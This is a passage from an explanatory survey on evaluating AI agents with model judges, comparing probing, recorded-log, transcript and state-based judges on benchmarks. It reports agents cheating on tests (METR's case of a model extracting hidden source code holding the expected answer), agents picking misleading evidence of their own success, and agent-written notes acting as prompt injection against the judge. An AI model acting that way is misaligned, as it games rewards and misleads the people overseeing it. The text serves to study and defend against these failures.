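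A survey by You and colleagues compared five agentic judges, which use tools, several models or a planned series of checks, with three ordinary models trained to reason about which answer is better. All eight chose between pairs of responses in three standard benchmarks. The agentic judges had no uniform advantage. The best of them, TIR-Judge, can run code while it reasons. It led on two of the benchmarks, including RM-Bench, where it scored 83.7 against 73.9 for the best ordinary model. On JudgeBench it scored 66.7, against 67.7 for the best ordinary model. The other four agentic judges were behind the best ordinary model on both RM-Bench and JudgeBench, some by more than 20 points.

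The judges had different underlying models and training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the extra steps. There was also no environment for the judges to probe. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about probing, but it fits the argument from the data-processing inequality that a planned series of checks on the same text cannot supply a fact the text lacks. A developer who pays for an agentic judge should confirm that it can access the records needed to reach a verdict.

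### Keeping the judge from changing the result

A judge that can operate the environment can also damage it, or complete the task that the agent failed. According to ProRe's planning prompt, the evaluator only navigates and looks. But two of the sample goals that the prompt gives the reasoner to imitate would change the environment, one by setting the week to start on Monday in a calendar app and the other by marking a book as read. The evaluator works from its usual prompt for operating a phone, with the probing task as its goal. If the reasoner wrote a similar probing task, the evaluator might correct the calendar setting itself and then find it correct.

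ProRe filters out claims about changes the evaluator itself made, which offers partial protection. Removing the filter, which also drops irrelevant claims, lowered accuracy on AndroidWorld by 1.7 points, or about two runs. But filtering out a claim does not undo the change it describes. If the evaluator accidentally saves a file that the first agent had left unsaved, the next probe will find it saved.

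The simplest safeguard is a read-only account. In the shop, the judge could use a database login that can only read the orders, refunds and customers tables. Read-only access is harder to enforce on a graphical interface, where opening a message marks it as read and starting an app may trigger a synchronisation. VAGEN can restrict its judge to inspection when collecting several verdicts on one run, so the state stays the same and the judge can repeat the check on one machine without resetting it each time.

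When the judge has to click through windows, it should work on a copy of the environment. Restoring a full snapshot of a virtual machine is slow and takes a lot of storage. Repeating the agent's actions on a fresh machine uses fewer resources but may produce a different final state. Shi and colleagues replayed 327 candidate runs three times each and discarded six because the final state varied. *AJ-Bench* also left out desktop tasks whose final state was unstable, so its results are weak evidence of how well replay works in less predictable software. A copy may also lack outside systems. For example, a copy of the shop's database would contain the refund record but not the payment service's own record of the €80.

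A developer can measure the damage the judge does to the environment by taking one snapshot after the agent stops and another after the judge finishes. Any difference comes from the judge or from background jobs. To help tell the two apart, the developer can run a few copies where no agent has acted, with and without the judge, and compare the changes.

### When a probe finds nothing

Suppose the judge searches for a refund on order 1042 and finds none. The shop may not have issued one, the refund may be on a page the judge did not open, or the judge's account may lack permission to see refunds. A judge that treats all three cases as failures will reject many correct runs.

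The size of the problem depends on how reliable the probes are. If a probe finds the evidence for a successful run with probability $r$, and the judge rejects every run without evidence, it rejects a share $1-r$ of successes. At the 65% or so that V-Droid achieved on its probing tasks, this would be 35%. ProRe rejected far fewer because its verdict also uses claims from the transcript. After $k$ independent probes, the share would fall to

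$$(1-r)^k,$$

which is 12% for two probes and 4% for three. Probes are rarely independent, however. A judge that doesn't know where the shop keeps its refunds will probably miss them every time, so the second probe should use a different route, such as a database query instead of the website.

Shi and colleagues observed this error when they gave their judge only the ability to operate the interface. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 judged better this way than from screenshots alone. Qwen3.6, however, accepted a much smaller share of the successful runs, because it sometimes took its own failure to find the evidence as a sign that the task had failed. Adding explicit conditions and tools that read files directly reversed this drop.

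A judge with a third verdict doesn't have to pass or fail such cases. Two separate systems from 2026, both called VeriCUA, include one. In the *VeriCUA* that trains its judge, the judge marks each condition as satisfied, violated or unresolved, and sends a second agent to examine only the unresolved ones. The other *VeriCUA* can abstain from a verdict on the whole run. A simple way to combine the conditions is to fail a run if any required condition is violated, pass it if all are satisfied, and otherwise leave it unresolved. Someone can review the unresolved runs, or a training program can skip them. The developer has to report how many there are, because a judge that abstains on every difficult run can look very accurate on the rest.

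The probe has to return the query's actual result, not just "not found", because a query that ran correctly and returned no refunds is evidence that the agent failed, while a timeout or a "permission denied" message is not. The developer can also add a control, for example by asking the judge to look up a refund known to exist for another order. If the judge cannot find that one either, the search is faulty.

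### When to look and when to stop

A judge that probes immediately may see a state that is about to change. The cancellation tool might only have queued the request for order 1042, so the order would still be "pending" a second later. If the software has a visible job queue, the judge can wait until the relevant jobs finish. Otherwise, it can check the record at intervals until it reaches a time limit. Two identical readings don't prove that nothing is still queued, so the interval should reflect how long the service normally takes. If a condition depends on an effect that takes days, the judge should leave it unresolved.

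The judge also needs a limit on its work. ProRe caps the probe at the number of steps the first agent took. This cap is easy to apply but can be too low when the agent gave up early. A cap on tokens would control the rare expensive runs that raised the average for GPT-5.5. If the judge reaches any such limit before settling a condition, it should mark the condition as unresolved rather than violated.

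Under the rule above, the judge can stop as soon as it finds one violated condition. In state B, a single query about the refund is enough. State A takes all three queries, because a pass requires evidence for every condition. Confirming a success therefore takes more queries than finding a failure, and a judge can reduce the number of queries by first checking the conditions that fail most often. For the trained version of VeriCUA, the reward depends on whether the verdict is correct and how the judge uses the probe, so the judge can learn when another check is worthwhile.

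### Evidence the agent can write

You et al. warn that access to an environment exposes a judge to *prompt injection*, in which text in the data acts as an instruction to the model. For example, an agent could leave a comment on order 1042 saying that the refund has been verified and needs no further checks. The agent need not do this deliberately. If the verdict is used as a reward and such comments happen to raise the pass rate, training will favour runs that contain them.

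A probing judge should therefore prefer records that the agent cannot edit. For the refund, the payment service's entry is better evidence than a comment on the order or a summary file that the agent saved. If the judge has to read free text, the developer can test the judge by planting a false claim of success in the environment of a failed run and checking whether the verdict changes.

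## Judging from recorded evidence alone

A judge can probe an environment only if the environment still exists and the judge has permission to enter it. *SmartSnap* (Cai, Qin and colleagues, 2025) notes that the sandbox an agent worked in is often gone by the time anyone checks the run. Hu and colleagues point out that many older finance and healthcare systems have no programming interface, and a company may refuse to let a judge read its payment records. In these cases the judge has only what someone saved during or just after the run, so the developer has to decide before the agent starts what to save.

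### What to save

*Specification-based Security Evaluation of Real-World Agents Tool-Calling under Long-Horizon Context Tasks* (2025) defines a very complete record. It contains every tool call and its result, plus a sequence of environment states

$$\Sigma = (\sigma_0, \sigma_1, \dots, \sigma_m),$$

where $\sigma_0$ is the state before the run and $\sigma_j$ is the state after the $j$-th completed call. The agent that cancelled order 1042 made three calls, so its record would hold four states. The intermediate states matter when an agent reverses a change, for example if it makes a private folder public for two steps and then restores the setting.

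Copying the whole state after every call is usually impractical. *Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 300 tasks, saves less for each run. It keeps the transcript outside the agent's sandbox. Many tasks use simulated services such as email, calendars and customer records, and each service keeps its own log of every request it receives, including the parameters. After the agent stops, a program runs the task's inspection commands in the sandbox and saves the results along with the files the agent produced. Reference answers and grading scripts enter the sandbox only then, so the agent cannot read them.

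A service's log is more trustworthy than the agent's account, but a log of requests does not show what the requests did. For order 1042, some of these records would be the same in the successful state A and the failed state B.

| Saved record | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | "ok" | "ok" |
| Requests received by the shop's service | cancel 1042, refund to original card | cancel 1042, refund to original card |
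| Payment service's own entries | €80 to card ending 4417 | €80 in store credit |
| Order 1043, before and after | pending, pending | pending, cancelled |

The developer should therefore save both each request and the changes it caused. If the service can't log those changes, a script can query the records that determine the outcome just before and after the run, and save each answer with the query, the time and any error message. This gives a passive judge the facts that a probing judge would have looked up, but only for questions that someone thought of in advance.

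Judging work on a screen takes more than the last screenshot. Cai and colleagues give the example of an agent that fills in a table correctly and then returns to the home page before it finishes. Some tasks also need a screenshot from before the critical action, because the verdict depends on what changed. For desktop applications, *OpenComputer* lists other state to save, including preferences, plug-ins, browsing history, bookmarks, project structure and file metadata.

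### When the judge has the logs and still misses the violation

Ye and colleagues tested whether more recorded evidence makes a passive judge more accurate. Their own grader combines code with a model judge. The code applies 125 safety rules across 86 tasks. Each rule forbids an action unless a stated condition holds. For example, the agent must not close a support ticket before someone has solved the problem. If the code finds a single violation in the tool calls or the service logs, it sets the task's score to zero. The code also looks for robustness failures, in which a tool returned a simulated error and the agent never got a successful response from it afterwards.

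For comparison, Ye and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash judge more than 2,000 runs by five models. It received the transcript of each run, including every tool call, and the full grading code, which contained the rules. In a further test, they also gave it the complete service logs.

| Judge's evidence | Safety violations missed (of 27) | Robustness failures missed (of 118) | False alarms (of 50 clean runs) |
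|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript and grading code | 12 | 15 | 0 |
| The same, with complete service logs | 12 (the same ones) | 16 | 2 |

The judge still found none of the 12 violations when it had the logs, although it then had both the rule and the records the rule applies to. If it had missed the violations because evidence was absent, the logs should have helped it find at least some of them, so the judge failed to use evidence it had. Ye and colleagues report that the judge could not apply a rule reliably over a long input and sometimes made excuses for what the agent had done.

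The paper is inconsistent about where the violations were visible. The main text says the code succeeded because it matched the parameters of tool calls, which are in the transcript. An appendix suggests that some violations appeared only in the logs or the final files. The judge never received the final files, so it could not have found a violation that appeared only there. But the safety rules match tool calls and logs, so the lack of those files probably doesn't explain the 12 misses.

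The two false alarms may be due to chance, since the true false-alarm rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 13%. Even a low rate would matter here because violations are rare. If the judge wrongly flagged 4% of 2,000 clean runs, it would raise 80 false alarms while catching 15 real violations.

The code had flagged all 27 violations, so by construction it missed none. To check the code, two annotators reviewed the disputed cases with all the evidence and without knowing which system had flagged them. They agreed with the code on all 12 safety cases and 13 of the 15 robustness cases. They also found a problem in 2 of 50 control cases that both the code and the judge had called clean. Ye and colleagues later repeated the transcript-only test with nine more models as agents. Across all 14 models, the judge missed 37 of 96 safety violations (39%, with a 95% interval of 29% to 49%).

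Ye and colleagues conclude that code should check every criterion that can be written as a rule. In one task, the user asks the agent to notify "Manager Zhang", and the contact list contains three people with that name. Emailing any of them without asking breaks the rule. Code only has to compare the recipient's address with a short list, and the check is the same whether the run has 10 steps or 200. Model judges score only open-ended criteria, such as the quality of a text. On those criteria, they matched people's scores exactly on 95% of 300 sampled items.

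This division leaves a gap, because code cannot flag a harm that nobody wrote a rule for, and 214 of the 300 tasks have no safety rules. The experiment also tested only one judge model and gave it the logs in full. A stronger model might have done better, and so might the same model given only the relevant log entries, since a judge often needs only a small part of a source. The result may not apply to records that add new information. The service logs mostly repeated requests already in the transcript, whereas the payment service's entry for order 1042 would be new.

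### Building a better reader

Many criteria can't be written as rules, and for those the judge's design makes a large difference. Rosset and colleagues developed the Universal Verifier to judge agents that use websites. It reads the task, the actions, the final answer and the screenshots, but cannot open the site.

The verifier writes its scoring criteria from the task alone, before it sees the run. In earlier versions, a single model call wrote the criteria and scored the run against them, and the model chose criteria that fitted what the agent had done. The criteria may include only what the task requires. One early set, for a task about finding a concert and songs by the performers, also included ticket details and web links that the user had not requested. Some criteria apply only in certain conditions. If the user wants organic blueberries, or ordinary ones if the shop has no organic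 ones, the verifier uses the run to determine which criterion applies.

The judge should deduct points for an early mistake only once when giving the *process score*, which measures how well the agent worked. In one task, the agent had to find the singer with the longest surname across two bands and report his net worth. It lost points for choosing Timberlake instead of Kirkpatrick, but not for then looking up Timberlake's net worth. A separate *outcome* verdict records whether the user got what they wanted. An agent that reaches a login page and has no password can get full marks for process and still fail on outcome.

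The verifier also selects screenshots for each criterion instead of putting them all into one request. A model rates how relevant each screenshot is to each criterion, and the verifier examines the most relevant ones. It scores the run once from the text of the actions and once with the screenshots, and treats any disagreement as a sign that the agent may have invented something. In one run, the agent reported a 6.2% improvement from a research paper whose abstract, visible in a screenshot, gave 2.8%. A final pass checks for side effects not covered by the criteria, such as a product the agent put in the cart when the user only wanted to compare delivery times. A typical run with 47 screenshots and three criteria takes 65 model calls.

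Rosset and colleagues compared the verifier with two earlier judges on 140 runs labelled by their own experts and 106 labelled by outside annotators. The WebVoyager judge reads the screenshots and the final answer. WebJudge selects a few relevant screenshots and reads them with the action history. Each cell below gives the result on the expert-labelled runs first, then on those labelled by outside annotators.

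| Judge | Model | Failures passed | Successes rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | GPT-4o | 45%, 60% | 24%, 12% |
| WebVoyager | GPT-5.2 | 10%, 28% | 44%, 18% |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 7%, 26% | 57%, 29% |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 1%, 8% | 32%, 31% |

Moving the WebVoyager judge to the newer model removed many of its false passes but made it reject more successful runs. With the same model, the Universal Verifier passed far fewer failed runs than either rival, so its design accounts for part of the gain. It still rejects nearly a third of successful runs. As a source of reward, it would mostly err by rejecting successes, which is safer than rewarding failures.

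The 8% false positive rate is a better guide to new tasks than the 1%, because Rosset and colleagues used the internal runs to develop the verifier. Even at 8%, many of the accepted runs can be failures if the agent rarely succeeds. The published rates imply that only about 18 of the 106 outside runs succeeded, so roughly a third of the runs that the verifier accepted had failed.

The verifier's kappa with the human labels was 0.64 on the internal runs and 0.58 on the outside ones, where kappa between two annotators was 0.53 to 0.57. But the labels are not fully independent of the verifier, because the outside annotators saw its reasoning after first judging each run alone. This led them to change about 17% of their outcome judgments, nearly always from success to failure, and the verifier's kappa with their individual judgments rose from 0.39 to 0.63. Some changes corrected real mistakes.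 One annotator had credited an agent's list of parcel services because they sounded plausible, then realised that no screenshot showed them. Other annotators may have changed their minds simply because they saw a confident verdict.

The annotators also read the same recordings as the verifier, so the comparison cannot reveal errors about state that the recordings don't show. Such errors may be uncommon in these web tasks, many of which ask the agent to find information or choose a product. In one published example, the agent is supposed to stop just before committing to a purchase, so the result is on the screen. A false-pass rate measured on such tasks is weak evidence of the rate for cancellations and refunds, whose results are in a database.

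A developer who builds a similar judge should repeat each test several times. With identical prompts, kappa ranged from 0.64 to 0.71 because the model wrote slightly different criteria each time, so an apparent improvement of 0.05 could be random variation.

### Inferring a final state from the transcript

Another approach is to have a model convert the transcript into a structured description of the final state, and then compare that description with the state the task requires. Chuang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026) call this description a *proxy state* in *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward*. They want to avoid building a real database for each benchmark. AppWorld, a benchmark with a real database, took 14 months and about 100,000 lines of code to build.

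Each test begins with a written scenario that gives the user's goal, the facts the user knows, the initial contents of the imagined database, the expected final state and the expected behaviour of the agent.

1. One model plays the user and talks to the agent.
2. When the agent calls a tool, another model plays the tool and invents a suitable response from the scenario and the current proxy state.
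3. A model called the *state tracker* reads the conversation so far and writes out the new proxy state. A request to change something counts only if the tool reported success.
4. At the end, a judge compares the proxy state and the conversation with the scenario. It decides whether the agent reached the goal, and if not, whether the agent or the simulated user was at fault.

The tracker rereads the whole history after each call instead of updating its previous answer, so that one mistake doesn't carry over into every later state. Three annotators checked 50 of its states and judged 46 correct.

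Chuang and colleagues report more than 90% agreement between their judges and people, but agreement was lower on the most important verdict, whether the agent had reached the goal. Two experts and the judge all agreed on that in 82.7% of conversations. They all agreed in 94.7% on whether the simulated tool had invented facts, and in 94.7% on whether the simulated user had. The average of the three figures is 90.7%, which may be the source of the reported "more than 90%". Three-way agreement is a strict measure because disagreements between the two experts also count against the judge. The paper gives the sample as 50 conversations, but no whole number of conversations out of 50 gives 82.7%, so one of these figures must be wrong.

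When Gemini 2.5 Pro replaced the original judge, the success rates of five agents fell by 5 to 12 points, but their ranking stayed the same. A developer could therefore use such a test to compare agents, but should not quote its success rate as the share of real customers who would get what they asked for.

These checks cannot show whether an inferred state matches a real one, because the simulated tools have no real database behind them. They read from the proxy state, so nothing exists that could contradict it. In a live shop, the tracker would have to work from the transcript $\tau$ and whatever it knows about the initial state $s_0$:

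$$\tilde{s} = f(s_0, \tau).$$

For order 1042, the transcript contains "ok" and the known initial state contains two open orders. The tracker would record 1042 as cancelled, €80 as going to the card and 1043 as pending. It would record the same in state B, where the last two entries are wrong. The list would look like a database record, but those two entries would be guesses.

A fuller record of the initial state could help. If the tracker had a snapshot from before the run showing that the card had expired, and information about how the payment service treats expired cards, it could infer the store credit. Without that snapshot, any model could only guess, because nothing in its input would show that the card had expired. A developer can make guesses visible by requiring the tracker to cite the step that supports each field, or to write "unknown" if no step does. The developer could measure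 how often the tracker is wrong by running it on transcripts from τ-bench and comparing each field with the actual database.

The method is better suited to evidence that is present but scattered, such as two partial refunds that together exceed the price of the order. If the tool results have a fixed format, though, code could total the refunds and would add correctly every time.

### Letting the agent collect the evidence

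While the environment still exists, the agent can look up the missing facts and add them to the transcript. In SmartSnap, Cai and colleagues train agents to do a task and then prove that they did it. The agent ends each run by submitting a short message and a list of step numbers. A program then retrieves the action and the tool's response for each listed step from the saved transcript, so the agent cannot alter the evidence it chooses.

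Under its instructions, the agent must submit a complete but short set of evidence, and take extra actions if the run does not yet contain proof. Suppose the agent clicks "Add extension" to install a browser extension. The dialog closes, but that does not show that the installation worked, so the agent looks for the extension's icon in the toolbar and submits that step. After the cancellation at the shop, the agent would open order 1043 and the refund record, so the judge would see both failures in state B.

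A verifier, DeepSeek-R1, reads only the task, the message and the chosen steps. It first decides whether the evidence is relevant, which includes evidence that clearly proves a failure. If the agent claims success, the verifier must base every statement on a particular step and assume nothing that the evidence does not show. Relevant evidence adds 0.2 to the reward, and a successful task adds another 0.8 if at least two of three readings accept it. Wrongly formatted output lowers the reward by a full point, and a small penalty grows with the amount of evidence.

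Cai and colleagues trained four models on 726 phone tasks and tested them on AndroidLab's 138 tasks. The table shows the share of test tasks each model completed.

| Model | Before training | Trained on ordinary examples | Trained on examples with evidence | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5% | 20% | 24% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12% | 20% | 30% | 30% |
| Qwen3 8B | 10% | 20% | 27% | 36% |
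| Qwen3 32B | 18% | 22% | 29% | 35% |

The gains over the untrained models are large, but the experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from collecting evidence. The examples with evidence came from two large models, including DeepSeek V3.1, and differed from the ordinary examples in other ways too. The experiment also lacked a comparison agent trained by the same reinforcement learning but with a judge that read the full transcript. Another language model, GLM4, scored the test runs from their transcripts, so an agent that had learned to make a run look convincing could have gained points without completing more tasks. Checking the phone's final state would show whether this happened.

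The larger risk is that the agent being judged selects the evidence. Every step it submits may be real and the selection still misleading. An agent could submit the screen that shows order 1042 as cancelled and leave out the one that shows order 1043 as cancelled too. The verifier's strict rule treats anything missing from the evidence as something that did not happen, which protects against unproven success but also clears the agent of any damage it leaves out. The length penalty also discourages the agent from submitting proof that other records are unchanged. During training, the average number of submitted steps fell to about 1.5, and Llama came to submit only its last screen. A tool response can also contain text that the agent wrote itself, such as a note confirming a refund.

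*SmartSnap* does not report how often its verifier accepted failed runs. Estimating that rate would require checking the final state for a sample of accepted runs.

*Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) describes an experiment on the same problem in software development. In one condition, the only evidence about a program is the tests that the agent wrote for its own work. In other conditions, a separate verifier writes the tests, sometimes from the specification alone, before seeing the program. The experimenters then freeze these tests. If the program fails one, the agent learns which guarantee the program broke and what input caused the failure, but never sees the test code. Every condition starts from the same program, which isolates the effect of who supplied the evidence.

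The shop's developer could do the same by choosing the three queries for order 1042 before the run, keeping them where the agent cannot access them, and saving the results when the agent stops. The agent could still submit its own evidence, for example to explain an unusual but valid route, but it could not replace those results.

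## Combining evidence from the transcript and the state

The three saved queries for order 1042 would show where the €80 went and what happened to order 1043, but not the steps the agent took. Suppose the agent first requested a refund of €800, the payment service rejected the request, and the agent then entered the right amount. The final database would look the same as after a careful run, but a shop deciding how much access to give the agent would want to know about the first attempt.

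An unchanged database is ambiguous too. A record may be unchanged because the agent refused an improper request, tried to carry it out and failed, or crashed. *OpenAgentSafety* (2025), a benchmark of harmful behaviour by agents, uses scripts to check the final files, databases and websites for unsafe outcomes. The scripts class a failed attempt at harm as safe, so the benchmark also uses a model judge that reads the run. The paper reports how often this judge called a run safe when a script had found actual damage.

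Whether to count failed attempts depends on what the developer wants to measure. *BeSafe-Bench* (2026) counts only harms that led to an observable change in the environment. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) leaves out harmful actions that were only proposed or were blocked. A developer who also wants to count attempts and intentions needs the transcript, preferably with the model's reasoning.

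### When cheating counts as success

How an agent reaches a result can greatly change its score. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. It reports the result as a *50% time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a disallowed strategy. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

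| Treatment of detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | over 270 hours | not given |

All three rows come from the same runs. Checking only the submitted answer would give the figure in the last row, which is about 24 times the figure in the first.

METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. The highest is far beyond the range METR's tasks can measure, and excluding the cheating removed all the data for several of the long tasks. Even the 11.3-hour figure depends on how much cheating METR detected, because an undetected case counts as a success. METR had access to the model's raw reasoning, and some cases might have been harder to detect without it.

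### Reading the logs behind a score

In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue that a score is not credible until someone has examined how the agents earned it. A coding agent that copies a fix from the project's later history gets the same score as one that found the bug, and an agent that fails because of a syntax error gets the same score as one that deletes a whole branch of the code.

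They tested their approach on the airline part of τ-bench, using runs by 13 models. They first looked for tasks that almost every agent failed, and for tasks on which the more capable agents did worse. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 then read the logs alongside the airline's policy and the expected answer, and people checked each task. The reviewers found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine, the expected actions conflicted with the airline's policy. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database, the tools or the grading. For example, one tool for upgrading a cabin changed only the price.

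The paper measures reliability with pass^5, the probability that an agent succeeds on a task in all five of five tries, averaged over the tasks. An agent with an 80% chance of success on each try has a pass^5 of 33%. Removing the faulty tasks raised the average pass^5 across the models from 20.8% to 40.0%, which implies an average of 1.6% on the removed tasks. The search for faults had started with tasks that nearly every agent failed, so removing tasks from that group was bound to raise the average. The result therefore depends on the manual review being right about the faults.

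The logs also showed why some agents failed. In 13 of the remaining tasks, the simulated customer presses the agent to break the airline's policy. A model judge counted how often the agent gave in and granted an improper credit, refund or upgrade. GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash, although the two had similar pass^5 scores. A database check would fail both a run with an improper refund and a run in which the agent booked the wrong seat, so the airline needs the transcript to learn that a customer talked the agent into the refund.

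Kirgis and colleagues respond to the objection that a well-built benchmark would make log reading unnecessary. They accept this in theory but reply that designers cannot foresee every shortcut, especially on long tasks. They also respond to the objection that a success should count however the agent achieved it. They argue that a test should predict how an agent will behave elsewhere, and a shortcut may not work outside the test. The hidden source code in METR's test is an example, since a real software project has no file with the expected answer.

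The third objection, which is harder to dismiss, is that reading long logs at scale requires model judges, which also make mistakes. Kirgis and colleagues argue that finding a particular behaviour in a log is much easier than doing the task, and that a few readings cost less than many extra runs. Their results support using models to select cases for human review. GPT-5 found 23 of the 25 faulty tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 24, but they also flagged 12 and 9 sound tasks respectively. A developer who trusted the models would have thrown those sound tasks away. The people who set the reference labels started from an automated list, so the models may have missed more faults than these figures suggest. Another team, at Amazon, had checked the same tasks by hand and agreed on 41 of the 50.

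### The same judge with different evidence

Setia and colleagues measured what each source of evidence contributes by keeping the judge model and the definition of harm fixed and changing only the evidence. The *transcript judge* read the instruction, the agent's actions and its final message in one request. The *state judge* read the instruction and had tools for reading the environment, but did not see the agent's actions or final message. The *joint judge* had both the transcript and the tools. None of the judges could change the environment.

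Two of the three test sets come from DecodingTrust-Arena, a collection of safety tests. Agents work with files through a command line in one and use a browser in the other. The third, OS-Harm, contains 150 recorded desktop runs that people labelled safe or unsafe. The runs cover deliberate misuse by the user, instructions hidden in material the agent reads, and the agent's own harmful mistakes. In these tests, a missed harm corresponds to a false pass and a false alarm to a false fail.

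| Test set | Harms | Caught by both | State judge only | Transcript judge only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files | 44 | 28 | 11 | 2 | 3 |
| Browser | 22 | 5 | 16 | 0 | 1 |
| OS-Harm | 61 | 33 | 6 | 8 | 14 |
| Total | 127 | 66 | 33 | 10 | 18 |

Recall, the share of harms caught, follows from the last row:

$$\text{transcript: } \frac{66+10}{127} = 60\%, \qquad \text{state: } \frac{66+33}{127} = 78\%, \qquad \text{either: } \frac{66+33+10}{127} = 86\%.$$

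The state judge's lead comes entirely from the two DecodingTrust sets. On OS-Harm, the transcript judge caught 67% of harms and the state judge 64%. Eight of the ten harms that only the transcript judge caught were OS-Harm runs in which the agent complied with an instruction it should have refused, without changing the machine's state. One of the other two is probably a labelling error, because the suspicious network settings may have been there before the agent started.

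The labels explain some of this pattern, because each set favours the kind of evidence its labels came from. On the DecodingTrust sets, a program inspected the environment to decide whether harm had occurred, so harm that left no trace there did not count. People labelled OS-Harm from the recorded runs, so they could have missed harm that appeared only in the state, and a judge that found it would be marked as raising a false alarm.

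OS-Harm also has no live machine to inspect. Its state judge read recorded screens and copies of the files from before the run, without the agent's reasoning or commands. Recorded screens are part of the transcript as defined earlier, so OS-Harm provides little evidence about latent state. Its comparison is closer to comparing what the agent wrote with what the screen displayed.

Flagging a run whenever either judge reported harm increased false alarms. Of the 86 harmless OS-Harm runs that both judges assessed, the transcript judge flagged 6 and the state judge flagged 14. Combining their verdicts produced 15 false alarms, raising the rate from the transcript judge's 7% to 17%. The two judges raised no false alarms on the DecodingTrust sets, but this is weak evidence of accuracy because the file set had only one harmless run and the state judge gave no verdict on 26 of the 53 harmless browser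 runs.

### One judge with both sources

The joint judge, which had all the evidence, investigated much less than the state judge. Over the 150 OS-Harm runs, it averaged 12.6 tool calls per run, compared with 24.1 for the state judge. Counting only calls that gathered evidence, the averages were 7.4 and 18.5. Both judges used the same model and had the same budget. Setia and colleagues conclude that a judge with an account of what happened stops investigating on its own. In one browser run, the state judge found the theft of a payment card, but the same model returned "no harm" when it also had the transcript.

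The number of harms a judge catches is a better test than the number of calls it makes, because a judge may make fewer calls when it has already found some of its answers in the transcript.

| Test set | State judge | Joint judge | Either of the two separate judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files | 39 of 44 | 40 of 43 | 41 of 44 |
| Browser | 21 of 22 | 20 of 22 | 21 of 22 |
| OS-Harm | 39 of 61 | 42 of 61 | 47 of 61 |

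The joint judge missed harm in one more run than the state judge on the browser set, but it missed fewer harms on the other two sets. The paper's abstract says the joint judge missed more harms, which is true only for the browser set.

The advice to keep the verdicts separate has somewhat better support. Two separate judges caught one more harm than the joint judge on each of the DecodingTrust sets, but Setia and colleagues do not rely on margins that small. On OS-Harm, the separate judges caught five more harms with one more false alarm. This advantage shrank when GPT-4.1 replaced the DeepSeek model used in the main tests. In the GPT-4.1 test, which covered about half of OS-Harm, the separate judges caught 25 of 30 harms with 8 false alarms, and the joint judge caught 23 with 6.

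The OS-Harm labels also record whether the agent completed its task, and here the joint judge did better than the state judge.

| Model and judge | Agreement with people | Successes accepted | Failures passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, state | 83% | 69% | 10% |
| DeepSeek, joint | 87% | 61% | 1% |
| GPT-4.1, state | 76% | 68% | 18% |
| GPT-4.1, joint | 84% | 87% | 19% |

With DeepSeek, adding the transcript nearly eliminated false passes but made the judge reject more successes. With GPT-4.1, it helped the judge recognise successes and barely changed the false-pass rate. The GPT-4.1 difference could be due to chance (p = 0.24), and labels made from recordings probably favour a judge that reads the transcript. Still, the judges that improved in *AJ-Bench* also had both the transcript and tools. Setia and colleagues do not report results for combining separate judges' verdicts on task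 completion, so their advice remains untested there.

Separate judges may also be useful because the wording around a run appeared to affect the transcript judge's verdicts but not those of the judge given only the state, though the differences were not statistically significant.

Separate judges also cost more. With DeepSeek, the state judge alone cost about $0.036 per OS-Harm run, compared with about $0.021 for the joint judge, and separate verdicts add the cost of the transcript judge. A cheaper option might be to make a joint judge query the state and record its findings before it reads the transcript. This would directly address the drop in tool calls, but Setia and colleagues did not test it.

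### What each rule costs

To combine the two judges' separate verdicts into one decision, the developer can flag a run if either judge reports harm, flag it only if both do, or accept the verdict when they agree and send disagreements to a person. The following results are for the 147 OS-Harm runs on which both judges gave a verdict.

| Rule | Harms missed (of 61) | False alarms (of 86) | Runs for a person |
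|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript judge alone | 20 | 6 | 0 |
| State judge alone | 22 | 14 | 0 |
| Flag if either reports harm | 14 | 15 | 0 |
| Flag only if both report harm | 28 | 5 | 0 |
| Send disagreements to a person | 14 | 5 | 24 |

The last row assumes that the person is always right.

Suppose a missed harm costs as much as $m$ false alarms. The total cost, measured in false alarms, is then

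$$\text{transcript: } 20m + 6, \qquad \text{either: } 14m + 15, \qquad \text{both: } 28m + 5.$$

The either rule does less total damage through its errors than the transcript judge alone when $m$ is above 1.5. The both rule does the least damage of these three only when $m$ is below 1/8, meaning that a false alarm does more than eight times as much damage as a missed harm. The state judge alone is never the best choice on this set, because it misses more harms and raises more false alarms than the transcript judge. The ranking would be very different on the browser set, where the state judge caught 21 harms and the transcript judge caught only 5.

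These thresholds also depend on how common harm is. In this sample, 41% of runs were harmful. If only 1% were harmful and the error rates stayed the same, the either rule would catch about 10 more harmful runs in 10,000 than the transcript judge, but raise about 1,040 more false alarms. The rule would then be justified only if missing a harmful run were more than 100 times as bad as raising a false alarm.

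Setia and colleagues recommend sending disagreements to a person. If each review adds as much loss as $r$ false alarms, this rule's total loss is $14m + 5 + 24r$. That is lower than the either rule's loss when $r$ is below 0.42, so the rule makes sense when a quick look at a run is much less burdensome than acting on a false alarm. The judges agreed on 123 runs, and their error rate on those was 15%, compared with 20% for the either rule on all the runs.

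The judges can agree and still be wrong. Both called 85 runs harmless, but 14 of those runs contained harm. Under the escalation rule, no person would review those 14, so a developer who uses the rule should also have someone check a random sample of the runs on which the judges agree.

The names of the rules are easy to mix up when the verdict is about success instead of harm. Flagging a run if *either* judge finds a fault means passing it only if *both* judges find it acceptable. A program that instead passes a run when either judge accepts it lets through every false pass that either judge makes. If the verdict is used as a reward, this mistake would let the agent earn it by fooling either judge.

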